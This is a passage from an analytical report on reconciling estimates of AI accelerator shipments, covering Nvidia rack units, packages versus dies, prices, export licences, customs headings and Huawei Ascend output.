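| GB200 NVL36x2 with "Ariel" boards | 2 | 72 | 72 | 1 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 1 | 144 | 72 | 2 |

An "NVL72-equivalent" is 72 packages, whatever cabinets they are in. An order for 1,000 NVL36 cabinets is therefore 36,000 packages, or 500 NVL72-equivalents. The unit measures only the number of packages, so a Rubin rack and a GB200 rack each count as one, although the Rubin rack is much faster.

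The paired version, the NVL36x2, matters mostly for older forecasts. In *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024) expected most GB200 customers to choose it, because few data centres could power and cool a 120-kilowatt rack. Each cabinet of the pair needs about 66 kilowatts. According to Epoch AI, the single-cabinet NVL72 became far more common. A 2024 forecast of 50,000 "GB200 racks" could therefore mean 3.6 million packages if the analyst counted NVL72-equivalents, or 1.8 million if they counted NVL36 cabinets.

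Power per rack can help identify the form. CPU counts are less reliable because the Ariel board, which Patel and colleagues expected Meta to use for its recommendation systems, has one GPU per CPU instead of the usual two. They also described a version of the NVL72 that uses x86 processors instead of Grace CPUs, so a count of Grace superchips would miss its 72 GPUs.

Weekly rates, like monthly packaging capacity, have to be annualised with care. Nvidia said that by April 2025 the biggest cloud companies were deploying almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week. Multiplying by 52 would give about 52,000 racks for the year, but KGI's *Robust training & agentic AI demand to drive power, thermal, & optical spec upgrades* (2026) puts total shipments in 2025 at 25,000 racks, or 1.8 million packages.

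### Nomura's 60,000 racks and 1.63 million Rubins

In November 2026, the investment bank Nomura forecast 60,000 NVL72 racks and 1.63 million "combined Rubin and Rubin Ultra units" for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). The two figures are easy to misread as meaning that the 1.63 million GPUs go into the 60,000 racks, at about 27 per rack.

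The two forecasts cover different hardware at different stages. A fuller account in Chinese, *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%* (杨, 2026), describes the 1.63 million as chip supply and the 60,000 as shipments of finished racks. Those racks hold 4.32 million packages, so at least 37,000 of them would have to be Blackwell even if every Rubin package went into these racks.

There are probably far fewer Rubin racks than the 22,600 that 1.63 million packages could fill. In July, KGI expected only 5,000 to 10,000 Rubin racks to ship in 2026, which would hold 360,000 to 720,000 packages. In March, Nomura's own analysts had expected production of Rubin GPUs to stay low until the fourth quarter, with racks following later (Jeng, Lee and colleagues, *GTC 2026*, 2026). Many of the 1.63 million packages will therefore still be with assemblers at the end of the year, or in other products such as eight-GPU boards.

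Nomura's 1.63 million more likely counts packages than dies, because Jeng and colleagues describe Nvidia's planned Feynman GPU as a combination of several dies, so they seem to use "GPU" for the package. The rack forecasts alone can't prove this. If the figure counted dies, it would equal 815,000 packages, enough for 11,300 racks, which is closer to KGI's range.

The revisions also show that package and rack forecasts can change by different amounts. Nomura cut its Rubin forecast of 2.02 million packages by 390,000, enough for 5,400 racks, but cut its 2026 rack forecast by only 2,000. Converting the package cut directly into racks would have overstated the 2026 reduction. Nomura also raised its 2027 rack forecast by 9,000 to 75,000.

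Not all of Nvidia's accelerators go into NVL72 racks. TrendForce's *NVIDIA FY1Q27 AI Server Outlook* (2026) puts Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin racks at nearly 78% of AI server volume. If that is a share of GPUs, Nomura's 4.32 million packages in racks imply about 5.5 million in all, close to Morgan Stanley's earlier forecast of 5.4 million Nvidia chips for 2026. If it is a share of servers, the calculation doesn't work, because a rack holds far more GPUs than an eight-GPU server.

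### Rack prices are rising quickly

Converting a dollar forecast into racks requires a price from the same year. *輝達AI機櫃產品世代交替 預估明年NVL72產值貢獻可突破7100億美元* (高, 2026) reported TrendForce's estimate that NVL72 racks will be worth more than $710 billion in 2027, up 214% from 2026, though TrendForce expected the number of racks to rise by only a little over 50%. Most of the increase comes from the price, because a Vera Rubin system costs about twice as much as a GB300 system.

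These percentages imply about $226 billion for 2026, or $3.8 million for each of Nomura's 60,000 racks. That is in line with the $3.7 million to $4 million that Apple reportedly paid per GB300 rack. For 2027, $710 billion spread over 90,000 racks would average $7.9 million per rack, or about $110,000 per package. At the 2026 price per rack, $710 billion would buy about 188,000 racks, more than twice as many as TrendForce's growth rate implies.

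The same problem affects Nvidia's outlook of at least $1 trillion through 2027, which the company says covers only Blackwell and Rubin. At the $50,000 per package implied by the earlier forecast, $1 trillion would buy 20 million packages. If the second $500 billion is mostly spent on Rubin packages at $100,000 each, the total is closer to 15 million.

Converting current sales into packages also requires the new price. Nvidia expected $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. That would be roughly 200,000 to 260,000 packages at twice Epoch AI's GB300 price, or 410,000 to 530,000 at the GB300 price.

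### What "100,000 GB200s" means

GB200 is the name of the two-package superchip, but many people use it for just one of the superchip's GPUs. "100,000 GB200s" could therefore mean 100,000 packages in about 1,400 racks or 200,000 packages in about 2,800. Readers can often tell which is right from the power and price.

Patel and colleagues estimate that an NVL72 draws 123.6 kilowatts, which is 1.7 kilowatts per package or 3.4 per superchip. At the rack prices above, each package costs $36,000 to $49,000, including its share of the rest of the rack, and each superchip costs twice that. HSBC estimates that a superchip alone costs less, at $60,000 to $70,000.

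These two tests give different results for one large order. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on about 400,000 GB200s for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The price of $100,000 each suggests that they are superchips. But 400,000 superchips would fill about 11,100 racks and draw 1.37 gigawatts before cooling, more than the 1.2 gigawatts planned for the whole site. If the 400,000 are packages, the racks would draw only 0.69 gigawatts.

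The estimate in this case should rely on the power test, because a site can't run more racks than it has power for, whereas the $40 billion could include networking, storage and other equipment. The best estimate is 400,000 packages.

Microsoft's plans for Rubin are harder to interpret. NVIDIA (2026) announced that Microsoft's Fairwater data centres would "scale to hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA Vera Rubin Superchips". Read literally, that means at least 200,000 superchips, which would contain 400,000 packages and fill about 5,600 racks. The announcement gives no price, power or date for the full amount.

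According to *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026), Microsoft spent $3.3 billion on a 450-megawatt Blackwell data centre. Even if all that power went to GB200 racks, it could run at most 131,000 superchips, or 262,000 packages. So one site of that size could have "hundreds of thousands" of packages but not of superchips. Nvidia was describing several sites, though, so the literal reading, hundreds of thousands of superchips, is possible.

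Microsoft's plan can't be for deliveries in 2026, since 5,600 racks would be more than half of even KGI's highest forecast for Rubin shipments to all customers that year. A chip balance could record the plan as at least 400,000 packages and note that the number would halve if Nvidia meant GPUs.

The price test works only for purchases. SpaceX has a contract to supply Google with computing capacity from about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs until June 2029, worth about $30 billion according to EconoTimes. That is about $273,000 per GPU, far more than the price of a package or a superchip, because Google is paying for about three years of use. Dividing the contract value by a purchase price of $50,000 would give about 600,000 GPUs instead of 110,000.

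### Export licences: 35,000 GB300s

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, which it identified as GB300s. "Chip" suggests a package, but "GB300" is Nvidia's name for the superchip.

| Meaning of one GB300 | Packages per company | NVL72 racks per company |
|---|---|---|
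| One GPU package | 35,000 | 486 |
| Superchip with two packages | 70,000 | 972 |
| Board with four packages | 140,000 | 1,944 |

The first reading is the most likely, because the department described an amount of Blackwell chips and a superchip also contains a CPU. The four-package reading is the least likely, because it relies on a description of the GB300 board that Nvidia's technical article doesn't use. A cautious entry would be 35,000 per company, with 70,000 as the alternative.

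The total purchase price would show whether there were 35,000 packages or 70,000. At the $51,000 to $55,000 per package that Apple reportedly paid, 35,000 packages would cost $1.8 billion to $1.9 billion, and 70,000 would cost twice as much.

Humain's announced projects don't show which reading of the licence is correct, because they are much larger than the licence on either reading. On the November earnings call, Kress said Amazon's cloud business and Humain planned to deploy up to 150,000 accelerators, "including our GB300". That total may also include Amazon's own Trainium chips. Humain and Elon Musk's xAI were also planning a 500-megawatt data centre, with enough power for about 4,000 GB200 racks.

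If "equivalent" means that the licence limits computing power, measured for example by the total processing performance used in US export rules, a company could buy more of a slower product or fewer of a faster one. The number of packages allowed would then depend on which product it chose.

A licence is also only permission to buy, so a chip balance should list the 35,000 as an upper limit on future arrivals and add accelerators to the company's stock only when delivery records confirm them. If the company buys in several batches, each delivery uses up part of the same licence, so adding the licensed quantity to the deliveries would count those accelerators twice.

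### Customs headings

Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of numbered headings that has no heading for AI accelerators. They classify an accelerator as a processor when it crosses a border as a sealed package, as a computer part when it is on a board, and as a computer when it is in a server. The World Customs Organization, which maintains the list, recommends a unit of quantity for each heading, though countries can also collect other quantities.

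The table shows the usual headings for the parts of one GB200 NVL72 at each stage of assembly.

| Goods | Usual heading | Recommended quantity | Entry for one NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | 8542.32, memories | Number | 576 |
| GPU packages | 8542.31, processors and controllers | Number | 72 |
| Superchip boards | 8473.30, parts of computers | Kilograms | The weight of 36 boards |
| Server trays | 8471.50, processing units | Number | 18 |
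| Complete rack | 8471.49, computer systems, or 8471.50 | Number | 1 |

Heading 8542.31 covers processors "whether or not combined with memories", so a package with two compute dies and eight HBM stacks is one item. Boards are harder to classify. A customs office might treat a board as a computer part or as a working unit of a computer, depending on the board's design. Working units fall under heading 8471 and are recorded by number instead of by weight.

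The same accelerator can appear several times in customs records. Suppose a supplier sends 72 packages from Taiwan to a board factory in a second country, which sends 36 boards to a server factory in a third. That factory then ships one finished rack to the United States. The export records would show 72 processors, computer parts recorded by weight, and one computer, all for the same 72 accelerators. Adding the two counts would give 73, and adding each country's imports to its partners' exports would count every shipment twice. An analyst should choose one border and one stage of assembly, then convert only that entry.

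For boards recorded by weight, the conversion is:

Packages = net weight ÷ weight per board × packages per board

The weight has to be for the exact board, including any attached cooling parts. If the record gives only a total for heading 8473.30, that total will also include ordinary motherboards and other computer parts, and the weight alone can't separate them.

The declared value is often more useful. At HSBC's price of $60,000 to $70,000 per GB200 superchip, $1 billion of these boards would be about 14,000 to 17,000 superchips, or 29,000 to 33,000 packages at two per superchip. Counting each superchip as one accelerator would halve the total.

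Value also helps with counting accelerators in servers, because one item under heading 8471.50 could be a cheap office server with no accelerators or a rack with 72. A record of 1,000 items worth $1 billion could contain 300 NVL72 racks at $3.3 million each and 700 servers without accelerators at about $14,000 each, for a total of 21,600 accelerators. It could instead contain about 240 of the same racks and 760 eight-GPU H100 servers at $270,000 each, or about 23,400 accelerators.

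The two mixtures have very different contents but nearly the same number of accelerators, because GPUs account for most of the value in both. The item count is 1,000 in both cases, so it is almost no help. The value is a useful guide only if the expensive goods are AI servers, so the analyst still needs the product names from invoices or shipping records.

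## How often the counting unit explains conflicting estimates

Published estimates of the same chips sometimes differ by a factor of two or more. Many current accelerators have two compute dies in each package, so a source that counts dies will report twice as many units as one that counts packages, for the same number of chips. This explains the whole difference in some cases. In others, the sources disagree about how many chips exist, and halving the larger figure would only hide the disagreement.

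Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how often estimates conflict because they use different units. The cases below were hand-picked, mostly from disputes where units looked likely to matter, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in general.

### A test for a unit error

The two figures must cover the same product, period and region before any conversion between units. For example, the Chinese chip designer Cambricon sold about 39,000 chips in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates from the company's annual report that only about 25,000 of them were Siyuan 590 data-centre accelerators. Converting units would be a mistake here because both figures count individual chips, and the larger one is 56% higher because it includes small embedded chips.

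Once the figures match, an analyst can convert both to packages and split the gap between them into two parts:

Raw ratio = unit factor × remainder

The raw ratio is the larger published figure divided by the smaller one. The unit factor is the part of that ratio that comes from counting different units. It is 2 if one source counted the dies in a two-die product and the other counted packages, and 1 if both used the same unit. The remainder is the ratio after both figures are converted to the same unit. If the remainder is 1, the converted figures agree, and if it is below 1, the larger published figure becomes the smaller one after conversion.

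For a single Nvidia product, the unit factor is the number of dies per package. A mix of single-die and two-die products has a factor between one and two, so a search for gaps of exactly two would miss it. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, TSMC made 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, enough for 800,000 single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million two-die 910Cs. That is 1.85 million packages, so the unit factor is 1.57 and the remainder is 1.

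In the tally at the end of this section, a gap between two estimates counts as explained if converting them to the same unit brings them within 25% of each other. It counts as partly explained if the conversion narrows the gap but leaves them more than 25% apart, and as not explained if both sources already used the same unit. Some gaps can't be classified because a source doesn't give its unit and both readings are plausible. The 25% limit is a judgement, but Epoch AI's revenue method could be off by about that much even for the single-die Hopper.

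### Nvidia's 6 million Blackwells and Epoch AI's 2.54 million

Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwells. Epoch AI estimates sales of 2.54 million through the same month, made up of 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s. The raw ratio of Huang's figure to Epoch AI's is 2.36.

The two figures cover the same products and nearly the same region. Nvidia's total leaves out China, but this matters little for Blackwell because the chips Nvidia designed for China were older types. The sources disagree about the period. Benzinga's *Michael Burry Asks For Photos Of Warehoused Nvidia GPUs* describes the 6 million as four quarters of shipments, while the summary above the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* gives five. Four is almost certainly right, since Nvidia first reported large Blackwell sales for the quarter that ended in January 2025, and the October quarter was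 the fourth. A fifth quarter would add about a million packages to Epoch AI's estimate, putting it above Nvidia's total instead of below it.

The remaining step is to convert the unit. Epoch AI points out that small text on Huang's slide reads "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip", which identifies the unit more directly than the wording of the speech. The 6 million are dies, in 3 million packages. Counting packages halves Huang's figure, which reduces the ratio between the two estimates from 2.36 to 1.18 and the difference from 3.46 million to 460,000.

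Epoch AI suggests several reasons for the rest of the gap. Its Hopper estimate is slightly above Nvidia's total and its Blackwell estimate is below, so it may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. It also priced every Blackwell as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, although Nvidia sells some cheaper standalone B200s and B300s, as well as the less powerful B100. It may have the split between GB200 and GB300 wrong, or its Blackwell prices may be a little too high. Epoch AI rejects rounding as an explanation, because 2.54 million packages would be about 5 million dies, and the head of a public company would be more likely to round a sales figure down than up.

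Together, these reasons are enough to close the gap. Epoch AI counts about 300,000 more Hoppers than Nvidia does. At Epoch AI's 2025 Hopper price of about $25,600, those chips are worth $7.7 billion, the price of roughly 200,000 Blackwells. Lowering Epoch AI's average Blackwell price by about 9%, which is still within its own price range, would account for the other 260,000. This case therefore counts as explained by units, with a remainder of ordinary size.

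### Burry and the missing GPUs

News reports such as TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) gave the 6 million only as "units". The figure led to a public dispute in December 2025, when the X user Kakashii argued that the United States did not have enough data-centre power for so many Blackwells and that Nvidia's revenue was too low to account for them. Benzinga reported that Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, shared the thread and asked for photos or other proof of GPUs sitting in warehouses.

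*RE: Data Centre news* (2025), a post on a British investors' forum, quotes the power calculation. Kakashii assumed that 65% to 70% of the 6 million GPUs went to the US and would need 8.5 to 11 gigawatts. The US had added 3.8 to 4.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2024 and an estimated 4.5 to 5.0 in 2025, or about 8.5 in total. The Blackwell GPUs alone would have used all of that capacity, leaving none for AMD's chips, Google's TPUs or Nvidia's Hoppers.

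Kakashii multiplied a die count by a package's power. Dividing Kakashii's power figure by the number of GPUs gives 2.2 to 2.6 kilowatts each, which is right for a package but about double the correct figure for a die. Nvidia's March 2025 slide showed 600 NVL72 racks in a data centre that draws 100 megawatts, which is 2.3 kilowatts per package, or 1.2 per die, including cooling and other equipment.

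| Step | Kakashii's calculation | The same in packages |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwells shipped | 6 million | 3 million |
| Share in the US, 65% to 70% | 3.9 to 4.2 million | 1.95 to 2.1 million |
| Power for each | 2.2 to 2.6 kW | 2.2 to 2.6 kW |
| Power needed | 8.5 to 11 GW | 4.3 to 5.5 GW |
| Share of the 8.5 GW added | 100% to 129% | 50% to 65% |

The corrected calculation removes the contradiction, though power was still tight. The four largest US cloud companies bought 1.3 million Hoppers in 2024, which would need up to another 2.9 gigawatts at the rate on Nvidia's slide. Kakashii also noted that delays leave only about half of each year's planned capacity ready within the year. Some Blackwells may well have been uninstalled because no data center was ready for them, but the power figures are no longer evidence that millions were.

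Kakashii's revenue argument contains the same mistake, along with another that partly offsets it. According to Benzinga, Kakashii added $111 billion of data-centre revenue since Blackwell's launch to more than $10 billion from the end of 2024, and concluded that the total covered only about 4 million GPUs. That implies about $30,000 each, which is a price for a package, so the 4 million should be compared with 3 million packages. The raw ratio of 1.5 then splits into a unit factor of 2 and a remainder of 0.75, which means the revenue was too high for the number of GPUs Nvidia had claimed, not too low.

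The surplus has two likely causes. The $111 billion probably includes Hopper sales, because it matches Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's compute revenue from February to October 2025, which includes them. The $30,000 price is also probably too low, because Epoch AI's lowest price for a GB200 package is $33,000.

In *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, the writer Edward Zitron made a similar power estimate, assuming that 100 megawatts of computing equipment could run 50,000 Blackwells, or 2 kilowatts each. He concluded that 6 million would need 12 gigawatts, or 15.6 with 30% added for the rest of the data centre. With 3 million packages, the same method gives 6 gigawatts, or 7.8 with the rest of the data centre included.

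Zitron also tried to find the GPUs by listing announced projects, including 400,000 in Abilene and 260,000 for South Korea. His figures add up to roughly 960,000, and many of those projects were unfinished. That is 16% of 6 million but 32% of 3 million, so the counting unit explains part of the gap, but even the smaller total is about three times what he found. Companies don't announce every purchase, which probably accounts for much of the rest. Zitron also cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said Microsoft might have chips in stock that it couldn't plug in. That remark is better evidence of idle GPUs than either power estimate, because it doesn't depend on Nvidia's total.

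Nvidia did not immediately respond to Benzinga, and no published reply seems to point out the die count. In November, before the thread appeared, the company had answered some of Burry's earlier claims in a seven-page memo, which The American Bazaar described.

Readers had made the same mistake in March 2025 with Nvidia's figure of 3.6 million Blackwells for four cloud companies, which amounted to 1.8 million packages. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Has Sold Over Three Million Blackwell AI GPUs This Year*, reported 3.6 million units and said this was almost three times Hopper's sales.

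In *Blackwell sold 3x the 12 months number of Hopper GPUs, GTC*, a thread on a Motley Fool forum, one investor multiplied the 3.6 million by $35,000 to get $126 billion, and from that estimated $229 billion of compute revenue for the year. The investor found the result "still crazy" and asked what was missing. Another participant explained that Huang was counting each Blackwell twice, but later doubled the 3.6 million to 7.2 million chips, four times the number of packages.

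Counting packages instead of dies would have made the revenue forecast too low instead of too high. With 1.8 million packages, the same method gives about $115 billion of compute revenue for the year, but Nvidia had already earned $111 billion in the first three quarters. The corrected forecast would have been too low because it treated orders up to March as the whole year's orders.

### Bank forecasts that don't give their unit

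TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025* reports a JPMorgan forecast taken from a post on X. For 2026, the bank expected shipments of 1.8 million Blackwell accelerators, 5.7 million Rubin accelerators and 1.5 million Vera CPUs. TweakTown calls the accelerators "GPUs", which in 2025 could mean either dies or packages.

JPMorgan's forecast of 5.2 million fits Nvidia's sales better if it counted dies rather than packages. Epoch AI's and Nvidia's sales totals run to October 2025. Converting them to calendar 2025 means adding two months at the October quarter's rate of about 970,000 packages per quarter and subtracting roughly 200,000 packages for late 2024. This gives 3.0 million packages from Epoch AI's total and 3.4 million from Nvidia's. The forecast was 50% to 75% too high if it counted packages, but only 13% to 25% too low if it counted dies, since 5.2 million dies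 make 2.6 million packages.

The supply of CoWoS wafers suggests that the 5.2 million are packages. At 16 packages per wafer and a 90% yield, 5.2 million packages would need about 360,000 wafers, close to the 377,000 that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia used for all its products in 2025. Half as many packages would need only about 180,000, leaving more than half the wafers for Nvidia's other products. TSMC also packages chips weeks before Nvidia sells them, so a production forecast would reasonably be higher than sales.

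The 2026 figures are just as ambiguous. JPMorgan expected 3.8 Rubins for each Vera CPU, and a standard superchip has four Rubin dies in two packages for each Vera. If the figure counts packages, nearly half the Rubins would have to go onto boards without a Vera. But JPMorgan reportedly thought the number of Veras could rise if Nvidia got more packaging for them, so the CPU figure may reflect a shortage. The bank's later forecast of 700,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2026 also fits packages better, because 7.5 million packages would need about 630,000 wafers and 7.5 million dies would need only half as many.

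Other banks' forecasts don't show whether JPMorgan counted packages or dies. UBS expected Nvidia to produce 7.4 million GPUs in 2026, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's CoWoS demand is expected to see a massive yearly rise*. That is almost the same as JPMorgan's 7.5 million, so the two banks probably used the same unit. Morgan Stanley forecast 5.4 million for that year and almost certainly counted packages. JPMorgan's forecast is 1.4 times Morgan Stanley's if JPMorgan also counted packages, but Morgan Stanley's is 1.4 times JPMorgan's if JPMorgan counted dies.

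The test cannot show which unit was used when the gap is about 1.4 times. With two dies per package, a figure that is 1.4 times too high when read as packages is about 1.4 times too low when read as dies. Converting the unit reverses the gap without shrinking it, so only other evidence, such as wafers, memory or the bank's own definitions, can identify the unit.

A forecast from late 2024 has a similar problem. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expected to produce 450,000 Blackwell AI GPUs in Q4* reported potential revenue of $10 billion, or about $22,000 per GPU, and called it odd that Nvidia would sell Blackwells for less than H100s. The price may look low because Nvidia would make 450,000 packages in the quarter but sell only some of them. At $37,000 each, about 270,000 packages would bring in $10 billion. If the 450,000 were dies, the price would be $44,000 per package, slightly above Epoch AI's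 range for the GB200, but this explanation seems less likely because Nvidia was still counting packages at the time and analysts had little reason to count dies.

Epoch AI's own work contains another unresolved discrepancy. To estimate the packaging cost of a B200, Epoch AI divided Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue by a projected 4.5 million to 5.0 million Blackwells, which it treated as packages. If the projection covers 2025, it is 1.5 to 1.7 times the 3.0 million implied by Epoch AI's sales model. TSMC may have packaged chips that Nvidia had not yet sold, or the projection may have been too optimistic. But if the projection was originally a count of dies, the estimated packaging cost per B200 should be twice as high.

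### Huawei's output

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 805,000 Ascend accelerators. Huawei sold both the single-die 910B and the two-die 910C that year, so each estimate needs its own conversion to a common unit.

| Source | Ascend packages, 2025 | 910Bs | 910Cs | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 152,000 | 653,000 | 1.46 million |
| Epoch AI | About 800,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 1.4 million |
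| Bernstein | 700,000 | 350,000 | 350,000 | 1.05 million |
| Mizuho | 700,000 | Not given | Not given | 0.7 to 1.4 million |
| Bloomberg | Not given | Not given | 300,000 | Up to 1 million |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | Not given | Not given | 0.2 to 0.4 million |

The first row comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), and the Bernstein figures come from Epoch AI's summary. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports Mizuho's forecast, which combines the 910C with single-die models and does not give separate figures for them.

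The counting unit does not explain why SemiAnalysis and Bernstein disagree, since both counted packages. SemiAnalysis's total is 15% higher, and converting to dies widens the gap to 39% because SemiAnalysis expected far more 910Cs. The two firms nearly agree on how many accelerators Huawei shipped, but their different mixes of models make the gap in computing power larger than the totals suggest.

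Bloomberg's report, republished as Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, is the clearest about its unit, giving a figure of up to 1 million dies for 2025. It also says Huawei was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs that year and had reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects. Those 300,000 would use 600,000 dies. If the other 400,000 dies went into 910Bs, Huawei would make 700,000 packages, the same as Bernstein's total. The 43% gap between 1 million and 700,000 would then come entirely from the difference in units.

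SemiAnalysis's figure of 653,000 910Cs is 2.2 times Bloomberg's 300,000, but probably not because SemiAnalysis counted dies and Bloomberg counted packages. At two dies per package, 653,000 dies would make about 327,000 packages, close to Bloomberg's number. But SemiAnalysis also estimates that China had obtained 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million "910C packages", or about eight stacks each, so it was evidently using "910C" for the package. The two sources disagree about how many dies Huawei used. Bloomberg gives at most 1 million, while SemiAnalysis's figures imply nearly 1.5 million.

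Changing the unit cannot reconcile the Commerce Department's figure with SemiAnalysis's, because the official figure is too low. Even if all 200,000 chips were 910Cs, they would contain only 400,000 dies, less than a third of SemiAnalysis's number. It is also unclear what the official figure covers. TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's estimate as the number of advanced chips China could produce, for uses such as AI training or smartphones. Epoch AI thinks it may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. That would exclude accelerators with TSMC dies, which Patel and colleagues say kept Huawei's production going through 2024 and 2025. They call the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

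For 2026, the estimates published in September 2025 were even further apart. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned about 1.6 million dies across two types of chip. Patel and colleagues expected enough memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, because CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, would be able to make only about 2 million HBM stacks. Bloomberg's figure is 5.3 to 6.4 times as large. Counting two dies per 910C raises the lower estimate to 500,000 to 600,000 dies and reduces the ratio to about three. The remaining gap is due to memory, because a wafer plant can make dies without HBM, but Huawei can't turn them into finished accelerators without it.

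Two other forecasts for Chinese chips use still different measures. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could get more than 5 million 910B dies in the last quarter of 2026 if the Chinese manufacturer SMIC gave Huawei half of its advanced capacity. The article equates these with 2.25 million 910Cs, which is consistent with two dies per package and a 10% loss. JPMorgan forecast 600,000 to 650,000 "700 mm2-equivalent" dies for Huawei. This appears to measure silicon area, so a 350 mm² die would count as half a die. A reader can't convert JPMorgan's figure to dies or packages without knowing the actual size of each die.

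### Gaps of about two between figures in the same unit

On 23 March 2026, after changing its method, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Amazon Trainium2 chips delivered from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Both estimates counted packages. Each package has two compute dies, so the ratio of 1.8 between the estimates could be mistaken for a correction from dies to packages.

The earlier estimate started from two large data-centre campuses that Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic, which Epoch AI thought held about 1 million Trainium2s by the end of 2025. To get a total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of Anthropic's chips were at those sites and what share of all Trainium2s Anthropic used. Its current assumptions, 70% to 85% and 60% to 90% respectively, give 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon then disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure.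 Halving the earlier estimate because the chip has two dies would have given 1.25 million, which is close to Amazon's figure, but the difference did not come from counting dies.

Hopper is a useful control because each package has one die. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million H100s and H200s through October 2025, 8% more than Nvidia's 4 million. But the two figures aren't fully independent. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made its Hopper prices too high. The corrected model gave more Hoppers than Nvidia had reported, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total ended up almost the same as before the fix.

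Without that adjustment, the gap could be larger. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, while Huang put it at $100 billion. At Huang's average of $25,000 per GPU, $126 billion would be about 5 million Hoppers, or 25% more than he reported. The 18% gap that remains for Blackwell therefore doesn't indicate a second problem with the counting unit.

The 2024 estimates for Huawei's 910B shipments differed by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis and Bernstein put shipments at 450,000, but the Financial Times reported 200,000, according to Epoch AI. Counting dies instead of packages can't explain the gap because the 910B also has only one die, even though halving the larger figure would bring the estimates close together.

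A forecast can also halve because analysts have changed their minds. 3DTested's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025* reports that analysts cut their forecast for GB200 NVL72 racks from 50,000–80,000 to 25,000–35,000. Both ranges count the same 72-package rack, and the midpoint fell by a factor of 2.2. The new forecast was closer to KGI's later estimate of 25,000 racks shipped that year.

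The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. Epoch AI's estimates, based partly on a SemiAnalysis chart, can be as low as 500,000, with about 300,000 Trainium2s and 200,000 older chips. Omdia may have counted something other than packages, but the available figures can't confirm this because Epoch AI doesn't know how Omdia divided its total among products.

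### Tally

The table includes two cases from the previous section: the price of a Blackwell or Rubin GPU, and GB200 orders that could mean packages or superchips. Futuriom's *Michael Burry Says NVIDIA Is Putting your Pension At Risk* (2026) has a newer example of the second, a purchase of 100,000 GB200 GPUs and related equipment for $5.4 billion. That is $54,000 per package if the GPUs are packages. If they are superchips, it is $27,000 per package, which is below Epoch AI's lowest price, so packages are more likely.

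Differences in counting unit fully explain the conflicting estimates in seven of the 22 cases and partly explain them in three. They do not explain the conflict in seven others, and in the remaining five it is impossible to tell. These counts depend heavily on the choice of cases, and four of the cases go back to Huang's single figure of 6 million. The raw ratio between estimates was between 1.75 and 2.5 in nine cases, and units explained five of those. A ratio near two is therefore a reason to check the unit, but it does not prove a unit error.

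| Figures compared | Raw ratio | Unit factor | Remainder | Do units explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwells on one Nvidia slide: 3.6 million or 1.8 million | 2.0 | 2 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Blackwells to October 2025: Nvidia's 6 million, Epoch AI's 2.54 million | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Power for US Blackwells: 8.5 to 11 GW, or 4.3 to 5.5 GW | 2.0 | 2 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Price per Blackwell or Rubin GPU: $50,000 or $25,000 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.0 | Yes |
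| GB200 orders read as superchips or as packages | 2.0 | 2 | 1.0 | Yes |
| TSMC's Ascend dies and the packages they could make | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Huawei, 2025: Bloomberg's 1 million dies, Bernstein's 700,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | Yes, if the other dies went into 910Bs |
| Blackwells: Nvidia's 6 million, Kakashii's 4 million from revenue | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 | Partly |
| Blackwells: Nvidia's 6 million, about 960,000 in Zitron's list | 6.3 | 2 | 3.1 | Partly |
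| Huawei, 2026: 1.6 million dies, 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs | 5.3 to 6.4 | 2 | 2.7 to 3.2 | Partly |
| Huawei, 2025: SemiAnalysis and Bernstein | 1.15 | 1 | 1.15 | No |
| Huawei, 2025: SemiAnalysis and the Commerce Department | 4.0 | 1 | 4.0 | No |
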